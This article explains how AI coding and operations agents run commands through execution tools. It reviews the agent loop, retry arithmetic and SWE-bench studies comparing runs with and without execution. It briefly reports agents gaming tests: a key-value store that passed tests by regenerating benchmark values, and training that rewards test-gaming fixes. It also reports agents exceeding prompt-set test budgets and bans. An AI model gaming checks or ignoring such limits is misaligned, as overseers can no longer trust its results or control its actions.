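# Giving AI coding and operations agents execution tools versus text-only output

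## What is an execution tool, and how does it differ from text-only output?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Software companies build agents by placing these models inside other programs and giving them tasks. A coding agent reads, edits and usually runs software to complete a task such as fixing a bug. An operations agent watches, diagnoses or changes computer systems already in service, such as servers, databases and networks. With text-only output, a person or another program must carry out whatever the model proposes. An execution tool is an interface that runs the model's command or code and returns the result to the model.

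A command written in a reply does nothing by itself. It takes effect only when it reaches a shell, the program that reads commands and starts other programs, and a chat window is not a shell. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first tools for its chatbot, made the same point: a model's text can contain useful instructions, but following them takes "another process". Tools do not alter this. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tells developers in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a request in an agreed format, and a program around it, the harness, acts on the request. So an agent that explains how to restart a server and an agent that restarts it may contain exactly the same model. (In practice companies also train their models on the formats of common tools, which makes the requests more reliable.)

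### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, works internally. The harness first sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The shell tool's description gives its name, a line about its purpose and its arguments, including the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

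1. The model emits a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In Bolin's example the tool is `shell` and the command is `cat README.md`, which prints a file.
2. The harness parses the message, as any program reads structured data. If the message is malformed, the harness can send back an error and ask for another.
3. The harness checks permission. Depending on its settings it runs the command at once, asks the user first, or refuses. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuses a call, Anthropic notes, the model receives a rejection message where the result would have been, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.
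4. The harness runs the command in a shell that it controls. In the setup that Anthropic's *Bash tool* recommends, one shell stays open from call to call, so a file created by one command is still there for the next.
5. The harness adds the output to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. Many harnesses also pass on the exit code, a number that a program leaves behind when it finishes; zero means success.
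6. The model reads the longer context and chooses its next step, which is either another tool call or a plain message to the user. A plain message ends the loop.

Execution feedback is what a run returns, such as printed output, error messages, test results and exit codes. It reaches the model as more text, so the model learns about the computer only what the harness passes on. The sample code in Anthropic's guide merges ordinary output with error messages and omits the exit code, and the guide suggests cutting long output after 100 lines. The harness in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly when a command has succeeded and printed nothing, because an empty result is hard to interpret. Feedback from each run also makes the context longer. According to Bolin, Codex resends the whole history with every request, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before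 it answers, so a verbose test log takes up room that the model may need later.

### One bug, handled twice

In an invented example, an online shop imports orders from a file, and the import crashes on the date `2025-03-09T14:30:00Z` because the function responsible expects a bare date such as `2025-03-09`.

Suppose first that the model has text-only output. The shop's developer pastes the function and the error message into a chat. The model suggests replacing `strptime`, the Python function that reads dates in one fixed format, with `fromisoformat`, which also accepts times. The advice is sensible, but the shop runs Python 3.10, and `fromisoformat` accepts the final `Z` (which marks universal time) only from version 3.11. The developer copies the new line into the file, runs the tests, gets a different error and pastes that into the chat. The model suggests replacing `Z` with `+00:00`,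 an older way to write the same thing. The developer makes the change, runs the tests again and sees them pass.

With a shell, the same model makes five tool calls in this example. Each line below that starts with `$` is a command from the model, and the lines under it are what the harness returns, slightly shortened. `pytest` runs the project's tests, and `sed` replaces text in a file.

```
$ python -m pytest -q test_dates.py
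ValueError: unconverted data remains: T14:30:00Z
1 failed, 1 passed                          exit code 1

$ cat dates.py
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d").date()


exit code 0

$ sed -i 's/strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d")/fromisoformat(text)/' dates.py \
    && python -m pytest -q test_dates.py
ValueError: Invalid isoformat string: '2025-03-09T14:30:00Z'
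1 failed, 1 passed                          exit code 1

$ python --version
Python 3.10.12                              exit code 0

$ sed -i 's/(text)\.date/(text.replace("Z", "+00:00")).date/' dates.py \
    && python -m pytest -q test_dates.py
2 passed                                    exit code 0
```

In both cases, the model makes the same wrong guess and uses the same information to correct it. In the chat, the developer relays the model's commands and the resulting errors by hand. With the shell, the harness relays them, and the developer reads a final message and a changed file.

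The example somewhat overstates the benefit of execution. A model that wrote the `+00:00` version on its first attempt would have needed no feedback. Passing tests also prove only what the tests check. For a customer in Auckland, the moment in question falls on 10 March, so the shop might well consider 9 March the wrong answer, and the run would not have revealed this.

### Levels of access

Several setups fall between a chat window and a shell on a working server, and readers who overlook them can easily misread the evidence on execution.

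| Level | What the agent can do | The date bug at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Write a reply that someone else applies | Suggest a fix based on the lines the developer pasted |
| File access | Read, search and edit the project's files | Find the Python version if a settings file records it; test nothing |
| Bare terminal | Also run general commands, without the project's dependencies (the other software it needs) | Try the new line alone, perhaps on the wrong version of Python |
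| Full environment | Run the project and its tests | Work through the five commands above |
| Live system | Use credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to act on systems in service | Also release the fix and re-import the failed orders |

Agents at the bare-terminal and full-environment levels usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what their commands can reach. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division: a file system, a terminal, a sandbox that combines the two but cannot run the software, and a container (a packaged environment) with every dependency in place. The paper aims to train coding agents with fewer resources. Containers require the most resources because each project needs its own and many older projects no longer build.

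The researchers' "execution-free" agents do much more than output text. The instructions forbid the agent to run Python, tests or package installers, but it still has a file editor and a shell, and it explores the project over about 10 to 30 exchanges before it submits a change. When the researchers generated training examples under these rules, they discarded 35% of the runs because the model had tried to execute something forbidden.

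In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a comparable condition "Prohibited". They told three coding agents not to run tests and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled, but the agents could still edit files, run search commands and use a basic Python interpreter. Claude Code still started about 0.8 test runs per task, and roughly half of those produced a usable pass or failure. In a stricter check on one of the agents, the researchers blocked the test commands outright, but the agent could still edit files and explore with the shell.

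Many studies labelled "no execution", like these two, compare file access or a bare terminal with a full environment. Lin and colleagues report that execution made little difference to the number of bugs fixed, but their finding concerns the value of running the project for an agent that can already search and edit it. It provides very little evidence about how a model performs when it can only write. Yang and colleagues include a truly text-only baseline, in which a search program picks out files that seem relevant to a bug report and the model must write the complete fix from those files in one go. The model cannot open other files or run anything.

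### Operations agents

Operations agents do most of their work at the live-system level. Typical tasks include searching logs for the cause of an outage, checking why a server has run out of disk space, restarting a service that has stopped responding, undoing a faulty release, and adding machines when traffic rises. The first two need only permission to inspect the system (read-only access). Anthropic's guide to the shell tool gives small examples, such as `df -h` and `free -m`, which report free disk space and memory. The other three tasks need permission to change the system (write access).

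Text-only output limits an operations agent more than a coding agent. A developer can paste a whole function into a chat, and it will be the same an hour later. The state of a failing server is spread over many machines and changes by the minute, so a text-only model would need a person to run each query and copy back each result while the failure continued.

Mistakes also differ in whether they can be undone. A coding agent in a sandbox works on a copy of the project, and Claude Code saves each file before editing it so that the user can restore it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that actions on remote systems, such as databases, deployments and other services' APIs, can't be undone this way. Users have to control those actions through permissions set in advance.

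### How models came to run commands

Running the output of code models is older than giving the models a tool to do it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced OpenAI's first Codex model along with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Earlier researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference answer. Chen and colleagues ran each program against tests, about eight per problem, inside a sandbox with a firewall, since generated programs are often wrong and running them poses a security risk. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and it never saw a test result. A further-trained version solved 37.7% with one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers drew 100 attempts and kept any that passed. (The tests that did the selecting also did the scoring, so a user without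 those tests could not have matched the figure.)

In 2022 researchers began to let models use other programs while working on a problem. *ReAct* (2022) interleaved a model's written reasoning with actions. It distinguished actions, which return an observation, from thoughts, which don't affect the outside world and so return none. Every later harness relies on this distinction. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short Python program for each mathematics question and let an interpreter compute the answer. On school-level problems with large numbers, this beat the same model's written reasoning by about 40 percentage points, mostly because the model, when reasoning in writing, could set up a problem correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. PAL ran the program once, at the end, and gave its result as the answer. Gao and colleagues noted that the result could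 instead return to the model as it worked, but they kept the simpler design.

Commercial tools followed in 2023. OpenAI's plugins announcement in March included a Python interpreter in a sandbox with no internet access, and by July paying subscribers were getting it in beta, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). Between those dates, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced models trained to recognise when a request called for a tool and to reply with the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. Before that, developers had to extract tool requests from the model's ordinary prose. The model still only requested the call, and as the programmer Willison (2023) wrote on the day of the update, "Your code executes the function".

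SWE-agent (Yang et al., 2024) had a model work on real bug reports through a shell, with extra commands for searching and editing files. It resolved 12.5% of the 2,294 bug reports in SWE-bench, which come from public Python projects, compared with 3.8% for the best text-only system. The agent had file access and repeated attempts as well as execution, which the text-only system lacked. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), a later version, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a general-purpose shell.

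Command-line coding agents came into wide use over the next two years. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025, and people now run Claude Code from a terminal, a code editor, a browser or Slack, all using the same underlying loop. Execution has become routine in these systems. Lin and colleagues examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench and found that every combination of agent and model ran tests, on average 8.8 times per task.

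## Why would running commands make an agent more useful?

In the date bug from the previous section, a shell let the model see a fact that nobody had told it, find out that its fix was wrong, and change the file itself. A shell also lets a model compute a result with an interpreter instead of predicting it. These four benefits come from separate mechanisms, so a large gain from one is not evidence about the others.

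### Seeing facts that are not in the prompt

A model that writes a database query needs the exact names of the tables and columns. A customer's name might be stored under `name`, `customer_name` or `cust_nm`, and the model can't determine which by reasoning alone. With a connection to the database, it can look up the names before writing the query.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) compared how well models did when they wrote a single query or command and when they had up to ten turns and saw the output after each. The tasks were 1,034 questions about 20 databases, to be answered in the query language SQL, and 200 instructions for Bash, a common Linux shell, such as counting or moving files. With the extra turns and output, GPT-4's score rose from 9.1% to 73.7% on SQL and from 34.0% to 48.5% on Bash.

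The SQL result is easy to over-read. The single-turn prompt left out the schema, the description of the tables and columns, so the model was guessing at names. The researchers later added the schema to both prompts and reran some of the weaker models. GPT-3.5, which had scored 10.5% in one turn and 47.3% interactively, now scored 67.9% and 72.8%. Most of the original gain, at least for that model, came from information that someone could have pasted in. (The remaining five points are still worth having. The agents used the extra turns to inspect particular records and to try out different ways of joining tables.)

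The harness also ended each interactive run as soon as the output matched the reference solution, which a real user wouldn't have, so the model never had to decide whether it had finished. In a separate run with ReAct-style prompts, GPT-3.5 made that decision itself. It scored 58.7% on SQL but 20.5% on Bash, below the 34.5% it had scored on Bash with a single command. The scoring may explain part of the drop, since it was based on the last output and every changed file, so a stray command after the right one could spoil a correct answer.

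Pasting in the facts works when someone already knows which facts matter. The shop's developer had no reason to think of the Python version until the second error appeared.

### Checking a proposed answer

Running code can expose mistakes that are hard to spot by reading it. For example, dividing the integer 7 by 2 with `/` gives 3 in C++ but 3.5 in Python, so a Python translation that keeps the slash looks correct but fails a test that expects 3.

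Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) included this sort of translation among the tasks in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, with 560 problems and ten tests for each. GPT-4's first translations passed 77.3% of the time. The researchers then ran the tests, gave GPT-4 the results and asked it to revise its code, for up to ten rounds, though most successful repairs took three or fewer. The best version of this procedure raised the pass rate to 90.4%. When GPT-4 reviewed its code without running anything, the pass rate reached 78.4% at most.

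The model reached 80.9% when it learned only that its program was wrong, and 88.8% when it also saw the test results. The last point or two came from having it explain its own code. A failed test therefore helps mostly by giving the model information about the mistake.

These translation scores make the method look better than it is, because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to score them. The team's other Python task, a set of 500 short programming problems called MBPP, was fairer because the model saw only one of the three tests for each problem. GPT-4's score rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with execution and to 76.4% without it, so running the code accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

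Models of that period did worse still when they reviewed answers outside programming. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 200 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It got 95.5% right at first, but only 91.5% after reviewing and revising its answers, and 89.0% after a second review. GPT-3.5's score also fell, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review at any right answer, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. The outside signal helped partly by keeping the model from changing answers that were already right.

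Newer models can often improve their answers without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without any and found gains on most tasks. The largest gains were on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify by reading, where revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, the same model improved only from 11.0% to 13.5%, because it corrected 11% of all its answers but made 8.5% wrong that had been right.

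The strongest model in that comparison, Gemini Pro, gained less, perhaps because it already corrects itself before it answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tests models on errors planted in their own answers, similarly reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, recover far better than ordinary models do. Much of the difference seems to be habit, since adding the word "Wait" after the error raised accuracy from 4.5% to 79.3% in one ordinary model, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) likewise concludes that extra rounds of self-correction add little to models that already have it built in.

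Stav and colleagues did not test code, but it seems fairly clear from their work that a coding agent that catches its own slips while writing leaves fewer for a test run to find. Rereading still cannot reveal the agent's mistakes about a machine it has never inspected.

### Retrying with a check

A check is worth most when the agent can try again. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that a perfect check accepts right answers and nothing else. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the agent succeeds with probability

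1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78% with three attempts and 92% with five. The model succeeds more often because it can try again, even though it is no better at the task.

Real tests make mistakes. Let the check accept a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. In all other cases the check rejects it and the agent goes again. If the agent can continue for as long as it likes, some attempt will eventually pass, and the probability that this accepted answer is right is

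pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table works this out for p = 0.4 and t = 1, a check that never rejects a right answer.

| Chance that a wrong answer passes (f) | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts before one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 1 |

Extra attempts cannot lift an agent above the middle column, because the loop stops at the first answer that passes. If an agent is right on 40% of single attempts and its tests let through half of all wrong answers, retrying raises its accuracy to 57% at most. Weak tests also end the loop sooner, so an agent with bad tests can look more efficient than one with good tests. Wrong answers that pass reduce accuracy most on difficult tasks. With f = 0.1, the final answer is right only 53% of the time when p is 0.1, compared with 87% when p is 0.4.

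How much a check improves accuracy depends on the ratio of t to f. Even a strict check leaves accuracy at p if it accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how much repetition helps. If the further-trained Codex model from 2021 had had the same 37.7% chance on every problem, it would have solved 99% of them in ten attempts. It actually solved 77.5% in 100 attempts, because some problems were easy for it and others were close to hopeless, and repetition does little when p is near zero. Feedback can help with those hard problems in a way the formula leaves out, since an error message may raise p for the next attempt.

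Feedback from running code can also make an agent less useful when the tests are wrong. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied models that write their own tests. GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each HumanEval problem. About 90% of the expected outputs were correct, but a single wrong one is enough to fail a correct program, and only 59% of the test suites had every expected output right.

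Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5% of these problems at the first attempt. After one round of revisions using details of failures on tests it had written itself, it solved 87.2%. With the benchmark's tests instead, it solved 97.0%. In the formula, rejecting a correct program only leads to another attempt, but here the model rewrote the rejected program and sometimes broke it.

This is mostly a problem for easy tasks. When nearly every program is right, a failure is more likely to come from a bad test than from a bug. On harder contest problems, failures more often pointed to real bugs, and GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.3% when told only whether its program had passed. Chen, Tao and colleagues also showed the models how a program's variables changed during a run, without a verdict. The effects were small but mostly positive (Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 55.8% to 57.1% on the contest problems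 after one round), which suggests that watching a program run can be safer than trusting a doubtful test.

Tests without errors can still accept the wrong program, and an agent's own tests sometimes pass on a wrong fix. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made a key-value store, a simple kind of database, six times as fast. The new program passed every correctness test, but the benchmark used predictable values, and the program regenerated them on request instead of storing them. No one had specified that a database must keep what its users put into it. The researchers point out that even a formal proof would have covered only the stated requirements.

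### Computing instead of predicting

In one of the example questions in the PAL experiments, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes a program that amounts to `23 - 5 * 3`, and Python computes the answer, 8. Python could do the calculation just as easily if the 23 were a seven-digit number.

Gao and colleagues tested that replacement. On the original GSM8K questions, PAL solved 72.0% and written reasoning by the same model solved 65.6%. They then swapped one number in each question for a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL fell to 61.2% and written reasoning to 23.1%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined by hand, the written reasoning was nearly the same for both versions of a question, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of the drop.

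In a further test without the interpreter, the model still wrote Python but had to predict what the program would print. It solved only 23.2% of the original questions, so the gain did not come from reasoning in code.

Less than a year later, GPT-4 solved 95.5% of the sample that Huang and colleagues drew from the same collection without an interpreter, so the advantage was gone for sums of that size. It should last longer on tasks that are hard because of the amount of data. For example, an operations agent can count the failed logins in a two-million-line log with a one-line command, but would have trouble even reading that many lines itself.

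An interpreter guarantees the calculation, but it doesn't fix mistakes the model made in turning the problem into code. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as its main reservation about program-aided reasoning. If the model wrongly translates a problem into `23 - 5 + 3`, Python returns 21 without an error message.

### Completing the work

Suppose a user wants a chart of car prices and a model that predicts them from fuel economy. With text-only output, the user gets a script and then has to install the libraries, find the data, run the script and deal with whatever goes wrong. An agent with an interpreter can run the script itself and return the chart.

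In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated something close to this with a small open model they had trained to act by writing Python. The model downloaded a table, fitted a regression, drew the plots and used error messages to fix its own code.

Running commands makes an agent more useful because it saves the user work, which most benchmarks don't measure. InterCode ran the single-turn commands itself before scoring them, so a model whose one command was correct got full marks, although a user with a chat window would still have had to paste it into a terminal. The saving is trivial for a one-line fix, but it may decide whether anyone does a forty-step task at all when each step depends on the output of the last.

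How much an agent completes also depends on what it can do in a single action. In the main experiment on their CodeAct method, Wang and colleagues compared three formats for requesting tools: Python code, JSON (a structured data format) and plain text in a fixed pattern. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning and finance, most of which needed several tools. The best model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models.

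The harness in that experiment executed the requests in all three formats, including "text", so the result concerns the form of the tool. Without a text-only condition, it doesn't measure how much execution itself helps. Code probably did better because a program can loop over ten cities, keep the prices in a variable and pick the cheapest in one action, while the other formats need a separate request for each step. On a simpler benchmark with one tool call per question, the same GPT-4 version did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%), which fits that explanation.

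### Execution as a training signal

Execution also helps train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score can come from tests. For example, the agent receives a bug report and a sandboxed copy of the project, makes its tool calls and submits a change. The training program then runs the tests and, in the simplest scheme, awards 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. Nobody has to grade the work by hand or write a reference solution, so training can include a very large number of attempts.

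*Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes DeepSWE, an agent whose only reward in training came from the test suite. It resolved 42.2% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with one attempt at each. With 16 attempts per bug and a system for choosing among them, it reached 59%.

Choosing well among an agent's attempts does not always require running code. Jain compared two ways to pick the best of 26 attempts. One ran tests that a model had written to reproduce the bug, and the other had a model read the record of each attempt without running anything. The attempts picked by the first method resolved 43.7% of the bugs, and those picked by the second resolved 42.8%. Combining the methods raised the figure to 51.0%, so each evidently caught errors that the other missed.

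If a test used in training accepts a wrong fix, training rewards that fix, and the next version of the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones, including fixes that game the test. A model presumably keeps much of what it learned from running code even when someone later uses it without tools. If so, comparing today's text-only output with the output of a model that has an execution tool understates what execution has contributed overall, because the text-only model has already gained some of the benefit in training.

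### What running commands costs

The early experiments mostly compared one attempt without execution to as many as ten rounds with it, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation. Text-only models can also gain from more computation. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with a single answer and 88.2% when they took the most common of nine answers, without using tools or checking the answers. This method works only where answers can be compared and counted, which is easy for numbers but awkward for changes to a large project. Even so, a fair test of execution should give both sides a similar amount of computation.

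Running commands also takes time. At p = 0.4 and with a perfect check, an agent needs 2.5 attempts on average, so a ten-minute test suite adds an average of 25 minutes to the task. Quicker tests usually check less or resemble real use less closely, which raises f. Krentsel and colleagues expect this trade-off to become more important as code gets easier to write. They say the two main bottlenecks in software development by agents are faithful evaluation under conditions close to real use and human judgement about what the software should do.

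Command output also adds up, because a harness that resends the whole history, as Codex does, makes the model read every earlier result again at each step. If each call adds 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model has read a total of 55,000 tokens of results after ten calls and about 5 million after a hundred. Providers can store repeated text and charge less for it, but the model still has to find the relevant lines among the rest.

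In *InterCode*, that was already difficult within ten turns, even though the researchers cut each output off at 1,000 tokens. Nearly half of GPT-3.5's SQL commands in the main interactive condition failed to run, so error messages took up a good part of its context. Success rates levelled off as the turns went on, and in later turns the models often repeated commands they had already tried.

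## How much does running code help agents fix bugs?

Researchers usually measure this with SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The agent gets a report and a copy of the project from before the fix. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes a typical small task, in which a number-formatting function in the web framework Django loses precision and the official fix changes one line. Once the agent finishes, a scoring program applies its change to a clean copy of the project and runs two sets of tests. One set, hidden from the agent, checks whether the reported bug is fixed. The other checks that features that worked before still work. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which all the tests pass.

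Running every SWE-bench task is expensive, so most studies use a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had people screen, because some reports in the full benchmark were too vague to act on and some tests rejected valid fixes. SWE-bench Multilingual is a separate set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python.

Agentless (2024) offered an early hint that execution might matter less than people assumed. It replaced the agent loop with a fixed pipeline that located the relevant code, had a model write a repair and then validated the result. Its scores were competitive with those of agents that could run code at any point. But as Lin and colleagues point out, the pipeline removed both repeated execution and the model's freedom to decide what to look at next. Comparing Agentless with an agent can't separate the effects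 of these two changes.

### The same agents with and without execution

Lin and colleagues kept the loop the same and changed only the access to execution. They ran three agents on 200 tasks, the first 100 from Lite and the first 100 from Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model that anyone can download. Each agent tried each task once in each of five modes, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

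In the "Prohibited" mode, the agent could not run tests and had no project dependencies. Two other modes limited it to one and three test runs, respectively, and a fourth allowed any number but asked it to keep the cost in mind. In the fifth, it could run whatever it wanted. The table leaves out the three-run and cost-conscious modes, whose results were similar.

| Agent | Tasks | Resolved, no execution | Resolved, budget of one run | Resolved, unrestricted | Tokens saved by no execution |
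|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 14% | 68% |

Without execution, the two commercial agents resolved 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks on average than with unrestricted execution, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. Claude Code also finished in about half the time, taking 9 or 10 minutes per task instead of 17 to 21. Codex saved much less time. With unrestricted execution, it started only about three test runs per task, compared with about nine for Claude Code. It used several times as many tokens as Claude Code in every mode.

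The agents exceeded their budgets because nothing enforced them. When the prompt allowed one test run, Claude Code started about six per task and OpenCode started 11 to 13, about as many as OpenCode did with no budget. Lin and colleagues suggest that OpenCode did best with a budget of one because test output otherwise crowded its limited context. That is hard to reconcile with the number of runs it still made. OpenCode submitted a change more often under the budget (on about 75 of 100 tasks, compared with 50 to 56 when unrestricted), so perhaps the wording of the prompt made it more likely to finish.

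The ban on tests was also only an instruction in the prompt. When a stricter check blocked the test commands, Claude Code resolved 63 of the 100 Verified tasks, compared with 67 when it could run any command.

A gap of three or four points could easily be real without being significant in a study of this size. For Claude Code on Verified, nine tasks succeeded only with execution and six only without it. To pass the usual 5% threshold, those 15 tasks would have had to split at least 12 to 3, a gap of nine points. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data could rule out a gap of more than five points in either direction. Only one of the six comparisons passed, Codex on Verified, and only narrowly, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8 points. For the other five, the study found no significant difference but could not rule out a gap of more than five points.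 In all the Verified comparisons, including the rerun with blocked commands, agents did slightly better with execution.

Across the three agents, the outcome was the same with and without execution in 547 of 600 cases. In 29 cases the agent succeeded only with execution, and in 24 only without it. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that execution helps on some bugs and hurts on others about equally often. But each agent had only one try per mode, and a model's output varies from run to run, so these 53 cases don't establish that execution mattered for those bugs.

 

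Outcomes on individual tasks can change for little reason. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on all 500 Verified tasks with a prompt that asked it to write new tests, and compared the results with earlier runs that used the standard prompt. The model solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. So 11% of outcomes changed with no net effect on the number of tasks solved, slightly more than the 9% that changed when Lin and colleagues took execution away.

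### Why the test runs changed so few results

An agent can run code to find the bug before editing, or to check the fix afterwards. The commercial agents seldom needed to run code to find the bug. On the tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either mode. Claude Code ran code before its first edit on 55% of these tasks, but only about half of those runs returned a clue to the bug's location, such as a file name or line number. Many of the other runs failed because of environment problems.

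Checking the fix also changed less than one might expect. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts contained a single edit, whether or not the agent could run tests. When the fix was wrong, the agent's own tests often didn't reveal it. Lin and colleagues found that, among failed tasks on which the agent had run tests after editing, at least one test run passed on 81% of Claude Code's tasks and all of Codex's. These figures are approximate because the paper's tables give inconsistent counts of failed tasks. They also include any task with one passing run, even if other runs failed. Still, they suggest that f in the retry formula, the chance that a wrong answer passes the check, is high for tests that agents choose themselves.

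Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 attempts by 19 agents on Verified. They found twelve tasks that no agent solved, even though each needed at most ten changed lines in one file. The best agents found the right file every time, and their changes passed their own tests. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agent had misjudged which part of the program should change.

One of these bugs was in the plotting library Matplotlib. On some high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution internally. When a user saved the figure, the library stored the doubled value, then doubled it again on loading, so 200 became 400 and then 800. The official three-line fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent instead edited four files of display code to try to prevent the doubling. An agent that misunderstands a bug this way will presumably base its tests on the same misunderstanding,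 and running them more often won't help.

Lin and colleagues tested whether execution helps more with complicated bugs by sorting the Verified tasks by the number of separate places the official fix changes. For fixes in one place, Claude Code resolved 79.0% with execution and 72.6% without it. For fixes in four or more places, it resolved 23.1% with execution and 46.2% without it. They conclude that execution does not help more with complicated bugs, but the second group has only 13 tasks, so those percentages represent three successes and six. The size of a fix is also a poor guide to its difficulty, as the Matplotlib bug shows.

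### Larger gaps with other models

Ludwig and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA report much larger gaps. They list scores for four models on all 500 Verified tasks and all 300 Multilingual tasks, and say the harness was OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents.

| Model | Verified, without execution | Verified, with execution | Multilingual, without execution | Multilingual, with execution |
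|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 80.2% | 57.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% | 71.3% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% | 69.6% | 44.3% | 54.7% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 57.7% | 62.2% | 42.2% | 44.1% |

The first three models score 10 to 17 points lower without code execution. SWE-Hero-32B, which the researchers trained, scores 4.5 points lower on Verified and 1.9 points lower on Multilingual.

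Ludwig and colleagues probably copied the "with execution" scores for Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax-M2.5 from the models' developers, though, and measured only the scores without execution. The two Qwen3-Coder-Next scores are identical to the OpenHands scores in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which come from runs with a limit of 300 turns. Ludwig and colleagues report a limit of 100 for their own evaluations. The 80.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 matches the score that its developer, MiniMax, announced from runs in Claude Code, not OpenHands. These matches could be coincidences, but if the scores were copied, the turn limit and instructions changed along with execution, as did the harness for MiniMax-M2.5, so the table is not a controlled comparison for these models.

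Other runs of the same models with execution mostly gave lower scores. MiniMax reports 79.7% on Verified with the Droid harness and 76.1% with OpenCode, and an appendix by Ludwig and colleagues lists 75.8% with mini-SWE-agent. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* gives 67% in OpenHands with 100 turns. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* reports 64.7% with 100 turns and 66.5% with 500, on 484 of the 500 tasks. *Inference and Verification*, part of the documentation for the Uni-Agent harness, lists 64.2% for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 67.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

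The next table uses these scores to recalculate the gaps on Verified.

| Model | Without execution | Range of scores with execution | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 75.8% to 80.2% | 6.3 to 10.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% | 67.6% to 71.3% | 10.7 to 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% | 64.2% to 69.6% | 4.8 to 10.2 |

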